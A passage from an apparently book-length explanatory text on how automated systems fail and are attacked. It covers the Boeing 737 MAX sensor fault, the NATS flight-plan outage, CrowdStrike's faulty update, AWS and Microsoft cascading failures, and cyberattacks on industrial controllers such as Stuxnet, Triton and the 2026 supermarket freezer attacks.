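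When nobody can undo the harm, as with the two deaths below Cleveland Dam, the last term of the calculation has no sensible value. In such cases, it is more useful to compare the response time with the time until the harm becomes permanent. The river below the dam rose so fast that a correction taking ten minutes would have come too late for anyone standing in the channel, even if it had worked perfectly.

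This comparison needs the slow response times as well as the average, because the slow cases do the damage. Ghosh and colleagues report that Diviner, Meta's AI system for investigating incidents, took about 15 minutes to reach a final conclusion in the median case and 24 minutes at the 95th percentile. If harm became permanent after 15 minutes, about half of those investigations would finish too late. Even if it took 24 minutes, one in twenty would, and engineers would still need time to act on the result.

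### Four ways to reduce the loss

If the calculated loss is unacceptable, one option is to slow the process down. Halving a router's maximum order rate roughly halves a steady loss, provided that people respond as quickly as before. But the limit also applies when nothing is wrong, which may cost a trading firm or a busy network more than the errors do.

Limiting how much one error can affect is often cheaper. The payroll program could pay employees in ten batches, with a check after the first, which would reduce the largest single error from $30 million to $3 million. The check has to test whatever might fail. Knight installed its new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but the programme that used the code didn't start until 1 August, so the gradual installation didn't protect against this fault.

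Ghosh and colleagues found that the time from detection to mitigation was about 52 per cent lower in incidents where engineers used Diviner, though they compared groups of incidents and didn't run a controlled trial. In the earlier example of 40 unnoticed minutes followed by 20 minutes of repair, a cut of that size would shorten only the repair, reducing the whole response from 60 minutes to about 50. A more sensitive alarm could shorten the unnoticed period but would also produce more false alarms. Chen and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the monitor-detected incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services were already false alarms.

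The remaining option is to stop the system automatically. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but nothing enforced it automatically. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or $148 million a minute on average. At that pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone to read the number on the screen.

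## Where errors enter an automated process

Knight Capital's losses began with an update that reached only seven of eight servers. Errors can also enter an automated process through a faulty sensor, through input the programmers didn't expect, or through two automatic processes acting in an unlucky order. Investigators or the companies have traced a major failure of each kind in detail and explained why testing hadn't revealed it.

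### A faulty sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and at steep angles they tended to push the plane's nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. A small vane on each side of the nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If the measured angle passed a threshold while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots reversed the movement but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

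Every 737 MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading from just one. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), this design contradicted a requirement of the aviation regulator, the FAA.

In October 2018 the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted one of these aircraft with a second-hand sensor that read 21 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side. The sensor had passed all its tests after an overhaul in Florida the year before, according to slides published by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF (2020). Indonesian investigators concluded that the repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. The shop's procedures lacked a further check of the calibration, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019).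 The airline's mechanic was supposed to check the sensor again after installing it but didn't detect the error, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, describes simulator trials in which Boeing tested what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The trials did not simulate a false sensor reading as the cause, so the pilots had to deal only with the moving stabiliser. A real sensor fault would also set off a stall warning and messages about speed and altitude. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, and it classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

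The two sensors already disagreed as the aircraft accelerated down the runway, but the cockpit did not display the difference. Boeing's certified design included an "AOA DISAGREE" message for this, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air had not chosen. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report, the captain's control column began to shake at lift-off, which normally warns of a stall, and the cockpit displayed messages that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed.

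The first crew to fly with the new sensor stopped the error after several nose-down movements, when the captain used two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew then flew on to Jakarta by hand. But the captain reported only the speed and altitude messages and a warning light, not the nose-down movements or his use of the switches. The engineer who followed up his report used a troubleshooting procedure that did not include a test of the sensor's value, and then cleared the aircraft to fly.

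The next morning, 29 October, a different crew took off in the same plane. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered it until the last few pushes. All 189 people on board died. The previous crew had stopped MCAS by turning the switches off, but nobody had found the cause of the fault, so it returned when the plane took off with the switches back on.

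On 10 March 2019, a sensor reading on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off. The Seattle Times notes that a plane would usually risk stalling before it reached 20 degrees, and suggests that a bird may have broken off the sensor's vane. This crew apparently used the switches too, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that they later turned the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

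Software that rejected impossible readings would have caught the 74.5-degree reading. It might not have caught the fault in Lion Air's sensor, because adding 21 degrees to a normal reading can give a value that a stalling aircraft would really produce. Comparing the two sensors would have caught both faults. Boeing has since changed MCAS so that it acts only if the sensors agree, and only once in response to a false reading. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off when they disagree. A system that has to keep running usually needs a third sensor, so that it can use the two that agree.

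### Unexpected data: UK air traffic control

On 28 August 2023, a single valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the automatic processing of all flight plans for UK airspace. NATS, the company that runs the UK's en-route air traffic control, processes the plans with software that extracts the British part of each route and passes it to controllers. The software uses both the airline's original plan and a longer version, to which the European agency Eurocontrol has added points along the route.

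The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains how the software went wrong. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit point. It rejected the first two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, whose code, DVL, did appear in the original plan, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

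The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The backup system took over, received the same plan, applied the same logic and disconnected itself too. Both were down within about 20 seconds.

NATS had foreseen duplicate names. Its design guide described how to handle them, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code, and the formal tests didn't cover it. NATS argued in its own investigation that the failure required six conditions at once and that nobody could test every combination. The system had processed more than 15 million flight plans since 2018 without this combination occurring. The review panel replied that the two companies should have checked that the code met the written specification. That seems the stronger argument, since such a check doesn't depend on anyone predicting the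 six conditions.

An addendum to the review weakens NATS's case further. In June 2024, NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the software had a separate check that would have sent this plan to a person and continued processing the rest. Nobody at NATS had known about the check, which the supplier dropped when it rewrote the software in 2021.

The missing check was a latent defect, like Knight's Power Peg. A long record without failures is weak evidence against such defects. If this failure had occurred at random once every 20 months on average, NATS would have had about a 5 per cent chance of going five years without one. Only about two of those years covered the rewritten software, and the chance of no failures in two years would have been the same with one every eight months on average.

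Engineers received an alarm immediately, so they spent nearly all the response time finding the cause. The software's log didn't show which plan was faulty. Restarting the system didn't help, because a message queue resent the same plan each time the system reconnected. The engineer with the authority to restart the hardware was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the supplier at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure, and 19 minutes later the supplier told staff how to isolate the message.

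While automatic processing was stopped, staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 the system typically handled in a busy hour. NATS restricted flights to match the slower rate, and the review found no safety incidents resulting from the failure. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after it stopped. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost £75 million to £100 million in total.

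### How much a backup helps

NATS's two systems were in different rooms and had separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The flight plan therefore caused a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables parts meant to back each other up.

Suppose a main system and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But suppose a tenth of each system's failures come from causes that make both fail. These shared failures happen once in 10,000 demands. Cases where both fail at once for separate reasons add almost nothing to that rate.

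| Share of failures with a common cause | Both systems fail together |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 demands |
| 1 per cent | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10 per cent | About 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If two identical systems share a tenth of their failures, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as you would expect from multiplying their individual failure rates. A third identical system would barely help, because the shared faults would stop it too. Halving the shared faults would almost halve the pair's failure rate.

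Different software in the backup would reduce shared faults, though two teams can still make the same mistake. NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but told the panel that developing and approving it is expensive. A cheaper option was to keep the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. The supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have done this.

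### A defective update: CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon software looks for signs of attack on a computer. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where one bad instruction can crash the machine. CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files of matching rules so it can detect new kinds of attack. These files are separate from the product's AI models.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the program that applied the rules supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for five months, because every rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never needed the missing value. On 19 July the company released a rule that required a specific value in field 21. The program tried to read past the end of the list of 20 values, and Windows crashed.

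CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why several layers of testing missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in field 21. Another program, the Content Validator, checked each new file before release, but it compared the file with the definition, which also gave 21 fields, so the check relied on the same false assumption as the rule. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the new type with a sample rule, but it didn't release the file in stages or run each later rule through the program that would apply it.

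The first sign of the error was computers crashing around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, by which time more than 8 million Windows systems were repeatedly crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Withdrawing the file protected machines that hadn't yet received it. But Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many affected machines crashed again before they could download a corrected file. Staff had to start these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines often needed a recovery key first. At 15 minutes each, a million repairs would take 250,000 hours. By 29 July, ten days after the crashes began, about 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

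### Bad timing: Amazon Web Services

On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database that Amazon Web Services rents out, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region because two copies of a program had interfered with each other. Both copies maintained the database's entry in DNS, the system that turns names into the numerical addresses of machines.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the system. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan showing which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations, and each puts the latest plan into DNS. The failure involved two of them, here called A and B:

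1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so A began to apply it, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them.
3. A finally reached the database's main address and replaced B's new plan with its own old one. A had checked the plan's age only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
4. B began its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that A had just applied.

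This left the database's main address pointing to no machines. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the records. AWS ran three Enactors for resilience, but this fault could only occur with more than one.

Timing faults like this, which programmers call race conditions, are hard to find by testing. Each Enactor would have passed if tested alone. To expose the fault, a test would have had to delay one Enactor until another had finished and begun deleting old plans.

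New connections to the database began to fail at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 am. They also had to repair some of their internal tools.

That fixed the original fault in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's system for starting rented computers holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it has to keep renewing. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. When the database returned, the system tried to set up so many new leases that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work at 4:14 am and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases. The system had restored all the leases by 5:28 am, but a backlog of network settings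 left many newly started computers without proper connections until 10:36 am.

The outage also disrupted customers' services. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. The original fault alone accounted for less than a fifth of the disruption.

### Checking a process for these faults

Anyone assessing an automated process can start by listing every input it relies on. For the tank, these include the level reading, the set point that an engineer enters and any new software for the controller. The list should also include messages from other programs and the results of earlier checks, since Enactor A relied on a result that had been correct when it started. For each input, it helps to record who or what can change it and when the system last verified it. The same list will also help find places where someone could introduce a fault deliberately.

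The system also needs a way to handle impossible values. If the sensor in the 2.5-metre tank reports a level of 7 metres, the formula gives a valve opening of 250 per cent. The designer could program the controller to ignore such a reading, switch to a second sensor, or shut off the inflow and sound an alarm. A sensor stuck at 1.8 metres would trigger none of these responses, because that level is believable.

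Automated systems need separate tests for wrong responses and missing ones. During the AWS outage, the company's customer support site moved to another region. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-data system if that system failed to respond. Instead, the account-data system sent invalid responses, and the site locked out legitimate customers. For almost three hours, they couldn't open support cases, one of the main ways to report problems.

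The designer also has to decide how much of the system to stop after a bad input. NATS defended shutting down completely, because the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many. The panel thought the system should have set the plan aside. A compromise would be to pass the first faulty plan to a person and stop only if several more followed in quick succession. The person would have to deal with the plan promptly, since later messages might update it.

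It is worth checking what the backup shares with the main system. This may include power supplies and buildings, and less obviously software, data, updates and the tools that engineers need for repairs. One practical test, which would have taken about 20 seconds at NATS, is to feed the backup an input that has just stopped the main system.

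## Where attackers enter an automated process

Attackers can introduce errors into an automated process through the same readings, messages and updates that bring them in by accident. Low odds of an accidental error give much less protection against someone who is trying to cause one. NATS's software had processed more than 15 million flight plans before one happened to combine the six conditions that exposed a flaw. Someone who knew about the flaw could have filed such a plan at any time.

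An attacker could make the tank from the first section overflow by changing the commands. If the set point were raised from 2 metres to 3, the controller would let the level rise past the top of the tank, which is only 2.5 metres deep. An attacker could also falsify the measurements. If the controller always received a reading of 1.8 metres, it would keep the outlet valve too far closed, and liquid would flow in faster than it drained while the operator's screen showed nothing alarming. If the controller also used a supplier's delivery schedule, an attacker could make it set the valve wrongly by falsifying the schedule, without breaking into the plant. Finally, an attacker could disable the safety layer, such as a float switch that shuts off the inflow near the rim. This would do no harm by itself, but the next error, deliberate or not, could then make the tank overflow.

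### Commands: breakers in Ukraine and a valve in Norway

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' computers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen the passwords that staff used to reach the control systems remotely. The breakers worked as designed when they opened on the attackers' commands.

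The attackers also made the outage harder to end. They wiped computers, damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Workers drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. This restored power within about six hours, but the companies had to run parts of their networks without the usual automation for months. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks.

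A much simpler attack took place in Norway on 7 April 2025, when somebody remotely opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, on the west coast, and released almost 500 extra litres of water a second. The extra flow below Cleveland Dam in 2020 was about 550 times as large. Staff in Bremanger took about four hours to notice, by which time roughly 7 million litres had escaped. The river could carry far more, and nobody was hurt. In August 2025 the head of Norway's security service, PST, blamed pro-Russian hackers.

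### Measurements: Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked centrifuges at a plant in Natanz, Iran. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. One version of Stuxnet closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and another changed their speed. Ralph Langner, a German industrial security specialist who analysed the code, found that the valve version first recorded 21 seconds of normal readings. It then replayed them in a loop during the attack, so operators saw nothing wrong on their screens.

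The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, although ordinary breakdowns may account for some of the replacements. Journalists have reported that the US and Israel built Stuxnet, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

Checks that catch faulty sensors can fail against replayed readings. The 21 seconds of data replayed at Natanz looked plausible because they came from machines that were working properly. Comparing two sensors would have exposed the false readings on the 737 MAX, but it doesn't help if both signals pass through a controller that the attacker has altered. Staff at Natanz could see that centrifuges were breaking, but the data they would normally have used to find out why was false. An attacker on the network can't falsify a simple mechanical gauge on a pipe, but somebody has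 to read it in person.

### Outside information: a false tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell about 1 per cent within minutes, briefly cutting the value of the companies in the S&P 500 by some $136 billion. Prices recovered almost as quickly after the agency and the White House denied the report. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

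Many traders blamed algorithms that scan the news and trade on certain words. The speed of the fall fits that explanation, but people also sold after reading the tweet, and it's unclear how much of the fall the algorithms caused.

The hackers didn't need access to an exchange or a trading firm. Investors whose programs sold near the bottom didn't benefit from the recovery, because they had to buy back at a higher price or stay out. A firm could require a second, independent source before its software trades on a report, but it would then react more slowly to all genuine news and lose the better prices to faster competitors.

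### The safety layer: Triton

Many dangerous plants have a safety instrumented system, a separate automatic system used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading passes a limit. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware let the attackers rewrite the controllers' programs, which could have disabled this protection. Instead, the attackers accidentally triggered a shutdown of part of the plant when the controllers detected an inconsistency, apparently caused by a mistake in the attackers' code.

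The system shut the plant down safely twice, in June and in August. After the first shutdown, engineers looked for an ordinary malfunction, and the plant restarted with the attackers still in its network. Investigators found the malware only after the second shutdown. In 2022, US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute. It remains unclear what the attackers meant to do next.

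Engineers rate safety systems by how rarely they fail when needed, but those ratings mainly cover accidental faults. An attacker who can reprogram a controller and its safety system from the same engineer's computer can make both fail together, even if that would almost never happen by chance. The Saudi plant's safety controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left it set to allow changes.

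### Industrial controllers since December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, according to the country's computer emergency team, CERT Polska. They damaged equipment that grid operators used to monitor and control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. The attackers also tried to wipe computers at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people, but security software stopped them, and nobody lost power or heat. CERT Polska and the security company ESET linked the attack to different Russian groups.

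In the US, attackers have altered the programs inside programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers like the one that runs the tank. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with six other agencies, covers attacks since at least March 2026 on water, energy and local government sites. The attackers copied the controllers' programs, changed or deleted parts of them, and falsified data on operators' displays. They also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning its operators. At one site they left part of the normal program intact and added instructions that overrode the ones keeping conditions safe. The agencies reported operational disruption and financial loss in "a few cases".

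These attackers interfered with both measurements and safety functions, whereas Stuxnet's replay and Triton each targeted only one. Keeping the safety layer on separate equipment makes this harder, as long as the attacker can't reach that equipment too. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists controllers that run safety functions among the targets of another campaign, in which attackers used AI to write some of their tools. The NSA and four other agencies judged that those attackers were probably studying sites and preparing to disrupt them later, so the warning is not evidence that the campaign has caused damage.

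Hackers linked to Iran are now targeting exposed controllers in Britain as well as the US, and have gone from targeting one manufacturer's equipment to several, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2026). Britain's cyber agency has warned that some intrusions into exposed industrial systems and other internet-connected devices caused real-world disruption, according to CircleID's *UK Warns of Rising Cyberattacks on Exposed Industrial Systems*.

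The US agencies advise owners to take controllers off the open internet. For Rockwell controllers, they also advise turning a physical switch on the device to its "run" position. Like the key at the Saudi plant, this switch helps because a remote attacker can't turn it.

### Supermarket freezers in autumn 2026

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarket sites, according to *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a report by CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team. Freezers normally defrost briefly to melt ice. With the new settings, temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). At least 15 sites had fires, and stores had to throw away fresh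 and frozen food. The Intermarché chain reported losing "tens of millions of euros" in a single day.

France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. CERT-FR based the attribution on several indications, including traces of Farsi and the fact that the same servers had also been used to scout other industrial equipment with the unit's known methods. Prosecutors have opened a judicial investigation.

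A second wave hit about a dozen European countries on the night of 1 November, according to *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an analysis by the security company Sekoia. France's attribution covers only the first wave. No government agency had identified the second wave's perpetrators when Martin (2026) reported on it the next day in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*.

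Both attacks came at night, when few people were in the shops to notice the heat. The attackers also changed alarm thresholds so that maintenance staff wouldn't notice for hours, according to IntelFusions' *France blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket fridge attacks* (2026), a second-hand account of Sekoia's research. A freezer can break down at night by chance, but an ordinary breakdown is unlikely to also change the alarm settings.

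Staff who noticed the heat couldn't always stop it. Martin reported that a supermarket manager in southern Sweden said his staff couldn't adjust the temperatures while hot air blew into the freezers. According to ABC News' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026), a technician at a butcher's shop in Athens needed two hours to regain control, but the meat didn't spoil.

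An attack on many sites at once can also overwhelm the people who repair them. Suppose a refrigeration company has 100 technicians on call and each repair takes two hours, including travel. A single store's freezers would be working again in two hours, but if 700 stores fail together, the last ones will wait 14 hours. The company can shorten this by phoning every store with the same instruction, such as disconnecting the controller from the internet. But this only keeps the attacker out, and staff still have to restore the right settings. The head of a Belgian installation company said the affected units needed physical modifications as well as a software update to close the security gaps.

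French stores learned from the first attack. Within days, the number of Danfoss controllers in France that anyone could reach over the internet fell by 71 per cent, according to Poireault (2026) in *France*. But thousands of devices were still exposed, as Jones (2026) reported in *Thousands of refrigerator devices remain exposed following French cyberattack*, and less than three weeks later the second wave hit mostly shops in other countries. Unlike fixing a programming error, shutting out an attacker may only move the problem to someone with weaker protection.

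The weaknesses were ordinary. A security executive quoted by ABC News blamed controllers open to the internet, outdated software and default passwords. The manufacturers Danfoss and Copeland said most of the affected devices were discontinued products that no longer received security updates.

The law currently doesn't oblige manufacturers to fix such devices. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require them to support each product for a period that reflects its expected lifetime. In 2025, Danfoss cited European cybersecurity legislation as a reason for ending support for older products, because continuing would have obliged it to keep supplying updates. An owner may therefore have no update to install and have to isolate or replace the controller. Paganini (2026) reported in *CISA and the FBI Warn Of Attacks against Industrial Refrigeration Controllers* that US agencies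 have since urged owners of industrial refrigeration controllers to secure them immediately.

### How often attacks do damage, and what manual operation can save

Publicly recorded attacks that physically damage equipment are still rare, and several of the incidents above did little or no harm. Even during the freezer attacks, people sometimes responded in time. *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (movetheneedle.news, 2026), an article promoting a security company, reports that monitoring systems raised the alarm at 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland and staff took chilled and frozen products off sale as a precaution. Sekoia reported that attackers also reprogrammed cold rooms at three sites of France's blood service to heat to 110°C, but staff intervened. ABC News reported no damage to blood products.

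Shops connect their freezers so that a chain can monitor hundreds of stores around the clock, receive an alert before food spoils and let technicians fix faults remotely. Cutting the connection keeps attackers out, but an ordinary breakdown may then go unnoticed until morning. A chain could instead let the freezers send readings out while blocking commands from outside, but technicians would then have to visit a store to change a setting.

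News of a shutdown can also give the false impression that attackers controlled machinery. Companies often stop production themselves after an attack on their office computers, because they can't take orders or don't know how far the intruders have got. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, shut its pipeline for about five days after attackers used ransomware to encrypt files on its office network and demand payment to unlock them. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. Drivers still ran short of petrol, so a precautionary shutdown can do harm, but operators choose the order in which equipment stops.

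Some companies have kept working by hand after an attack. In March 2019, ransomware locked computers across the worldwide operations of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company disconnected its networks and switched to manual procedures where it could. Its smelters kept running, but the division that shapes aluminium into products lost about half its output in the first days. Hydro refused to pay the ransom and restored its systems from backups, but the attack still cost it tens of millions of dollars.

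Manual operation worked at Hydro and in Ukraine because workers could reach much of the equipment and run it without the computers the attackers had disabled. A Ukrainian crew could close a breaker by hand and leave it closed. If attackers hijack the only controller that can change a supermarket freezer's settings, staff can cut the power, but the food will still thaw unless they have another cold room.

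## How automatic recovery can spread a failure

The hijacked freezers kept heating because the shops had no backup to take over from the controllers. Large computer services usually have one. When a server stops responding, software moves its work to a healthy server within seconds, often before customers notice. Engineers call this failover. But the healthy server now has more work, and if it can't handle the load, failover moves the overload to the next server faster than anyone can step in.

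### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

This happened to Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, on 12 November 2026. Users reach their mailboxes through gateway servers, which accept each connection and pass it on. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the incident to a latent defect in the Windows software on these gateways.

The defect arrived in July with an update Microsoft had written only for the gateways. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, it involved a lock, which lets one processor core at a time use a piece of shared data while the others wait. Under heavy load, cores competing for the lock used up a server's processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, which have more cores. Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines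 with fewer cores, so the update passed. It then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

The preliminary report of 15 November, which Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) summarises, and the final report together give this sequence:

1. Some gateway capacity was out of service. The preliminary report put the loss at nearly 14 per cent and blamed an unrelated fault the day before. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance.
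2. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, failed over from another gateway to the one that Exchange Online used.
3. North American traffic reached its daily peak, and some servers stopped responding.
4. The service automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers, where the extra load set off the same defect.
5. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding.

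This was a cascading failure, in which each part that stops overloads the next. According to the final report, the gateways could normally have coped with the missing capacity, the Teams traffic and the peak together. Redirecting traffic was also reasonable, since it works well when the fault is confined to one server. Here all the gateways ran the same faulty code, so each redirection put another server at risk. NATS's backup failed in a similar way when it received the flight plan that had stopped the main system.

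Microsoft divides its network into partitions to keep a failure within one region, but they didn't contain this one. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracked the collapse using data from many broadband providers. Santiago and Chicago lost their Exchange traffic first, most of the US and Canada followed within eight minutes, and London, Brazil and India had lost theirs by 17:52 UTC.

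Infoblox dates the start of the outage to 17:35 UTC, and Microsoft to 16:20. Perhaps a few servers failed at 16:20 and the others took over their work for a while. If the trouble was visible at 16:20, engineers had more than an hour to reduce the load before traffic collapsed, but counting from 17:35, they had very little time. Half of the 32 locations that went offline had lost most of their traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft first notified customers about 20 minutes after the widespread disruption began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

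Restarting servers didn't help at first, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change couldn't quickly undo one that was months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier code. They began installing it at 7:20 the next morning, 15 hours after the official start.

365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, puts the end of the disruption at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began. Many customers got their email back sooner. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) reports that Redmond's own organisation lost service for nearly 18 hours. Infoblox's traffic data also show an outage of almost 18 hours, but it starts and ends over an hour later than the one Redmond reported.

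### Why a failure can outlast its cause

Suppose an online service has 100 servers, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and users send 8,000 requests a second. With 14 servers out for maintenance, the other 86 can handle 8,600, which is enough. If seven more fail, the remaining 79 can handle only 7,900, and each receives about 101. If an overloaded server then stops working, the others receive even more. When only 40 are left, each receives 200 requests a second, twice what it can handle.

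Repairing every server may not end the failure, because programs usually send a failed request again. A phone's mail app does this without its owner knowing. Suppose each program retries up to three times, and a share f of all attempts fails. The servers then receive:

attempts per second = 8,000 × (1 + f + f² + f³)

| Share of attempts that fail | Attempts a second with one retry | Attempts a second with three retries |
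|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 10 per cent | 8,800 | 8,888 |
| 20 per cent | 9,600 | 9,984 |
| 50 per cent | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| All | 16,000 | 32,000 |

If slightly more than a fifth of attempts fail, three retries push the load above the 10,000 that all 100 servers can handle. If only 86 servers are working, a failure rate of about 7 per cent is enough to overload them.

Many servers accept every request and put it in a queue. By the time such a server answers, the program may have given up waiting and sent the request again, so the answer is useless. If nearly every attempt fails this way, 32,000 attempts a second keep arriving at servers that can handle 10,000, and the service can stay down even though all 100 servers are in working order. The extra attempts would do little lasting harm if the servers answered 10,000 a second and instantly refused the rest. The backlog would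 then shrink, because only 8,000 new requests arrive each second.

To end this, staff have to cut new requests below 2,500 a second, because four attempts at each request would add up to 10,000 attempts a second. That means turning away more than two-thirds of users. Once the remaining requests succeed, the retries stop and staff can gradually let everyone else back in.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this kind of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A metastable failure keeps itself going after its original cause has gone. In their terms, the invented service is stable below 2,500 requests a second, because even retries for every request couldn't overload it. Between 2,500 and 10,000 it is vulnerable, meaning that it works normally but a brief shock can cause a lasting failure. Operators often run services in the vulnerable range because it is cheaper. To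 be stable at 8,000 requests a second, this service would need 320 servers, although 80 can do the ordinary work.

Bronson and colleagues consider the feedback loop the real cause of a metastable failure, since many different shocks could have started it. Investigators tend to blame the shock. A company that fixes only the faulty update or the broken cable may therefore have the same outage again after a different shock.

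Infoblox describes the Exchange outage as metastable. During the first hour, connection attempts rose to as much as 68 per cent above normal, while responses fell to about 73 per cent below normal. At that point there were roughly six times as many attempts per response as usual. The failure also lasted long after the American peak had passed and Teams had moved to another gateway. But the July defect was still on the servers, so it's hard to tell how long the waiting traffic alone would have kept them down.

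Metastable failures have caused many large outages. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) examined 22 such failures at 11 organisations and found that retries helped to sustain more than half. They attributed at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure. AWS's October 2025 outage had a similar loop, in which attempts to renew leases timed out and rejoined the queue. The researchers relied largely on published incident reports, which tend to cover long and embarrassing outages, so their sample can't show how common metastable failures are among all outages.

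### The FAA's network, one day later

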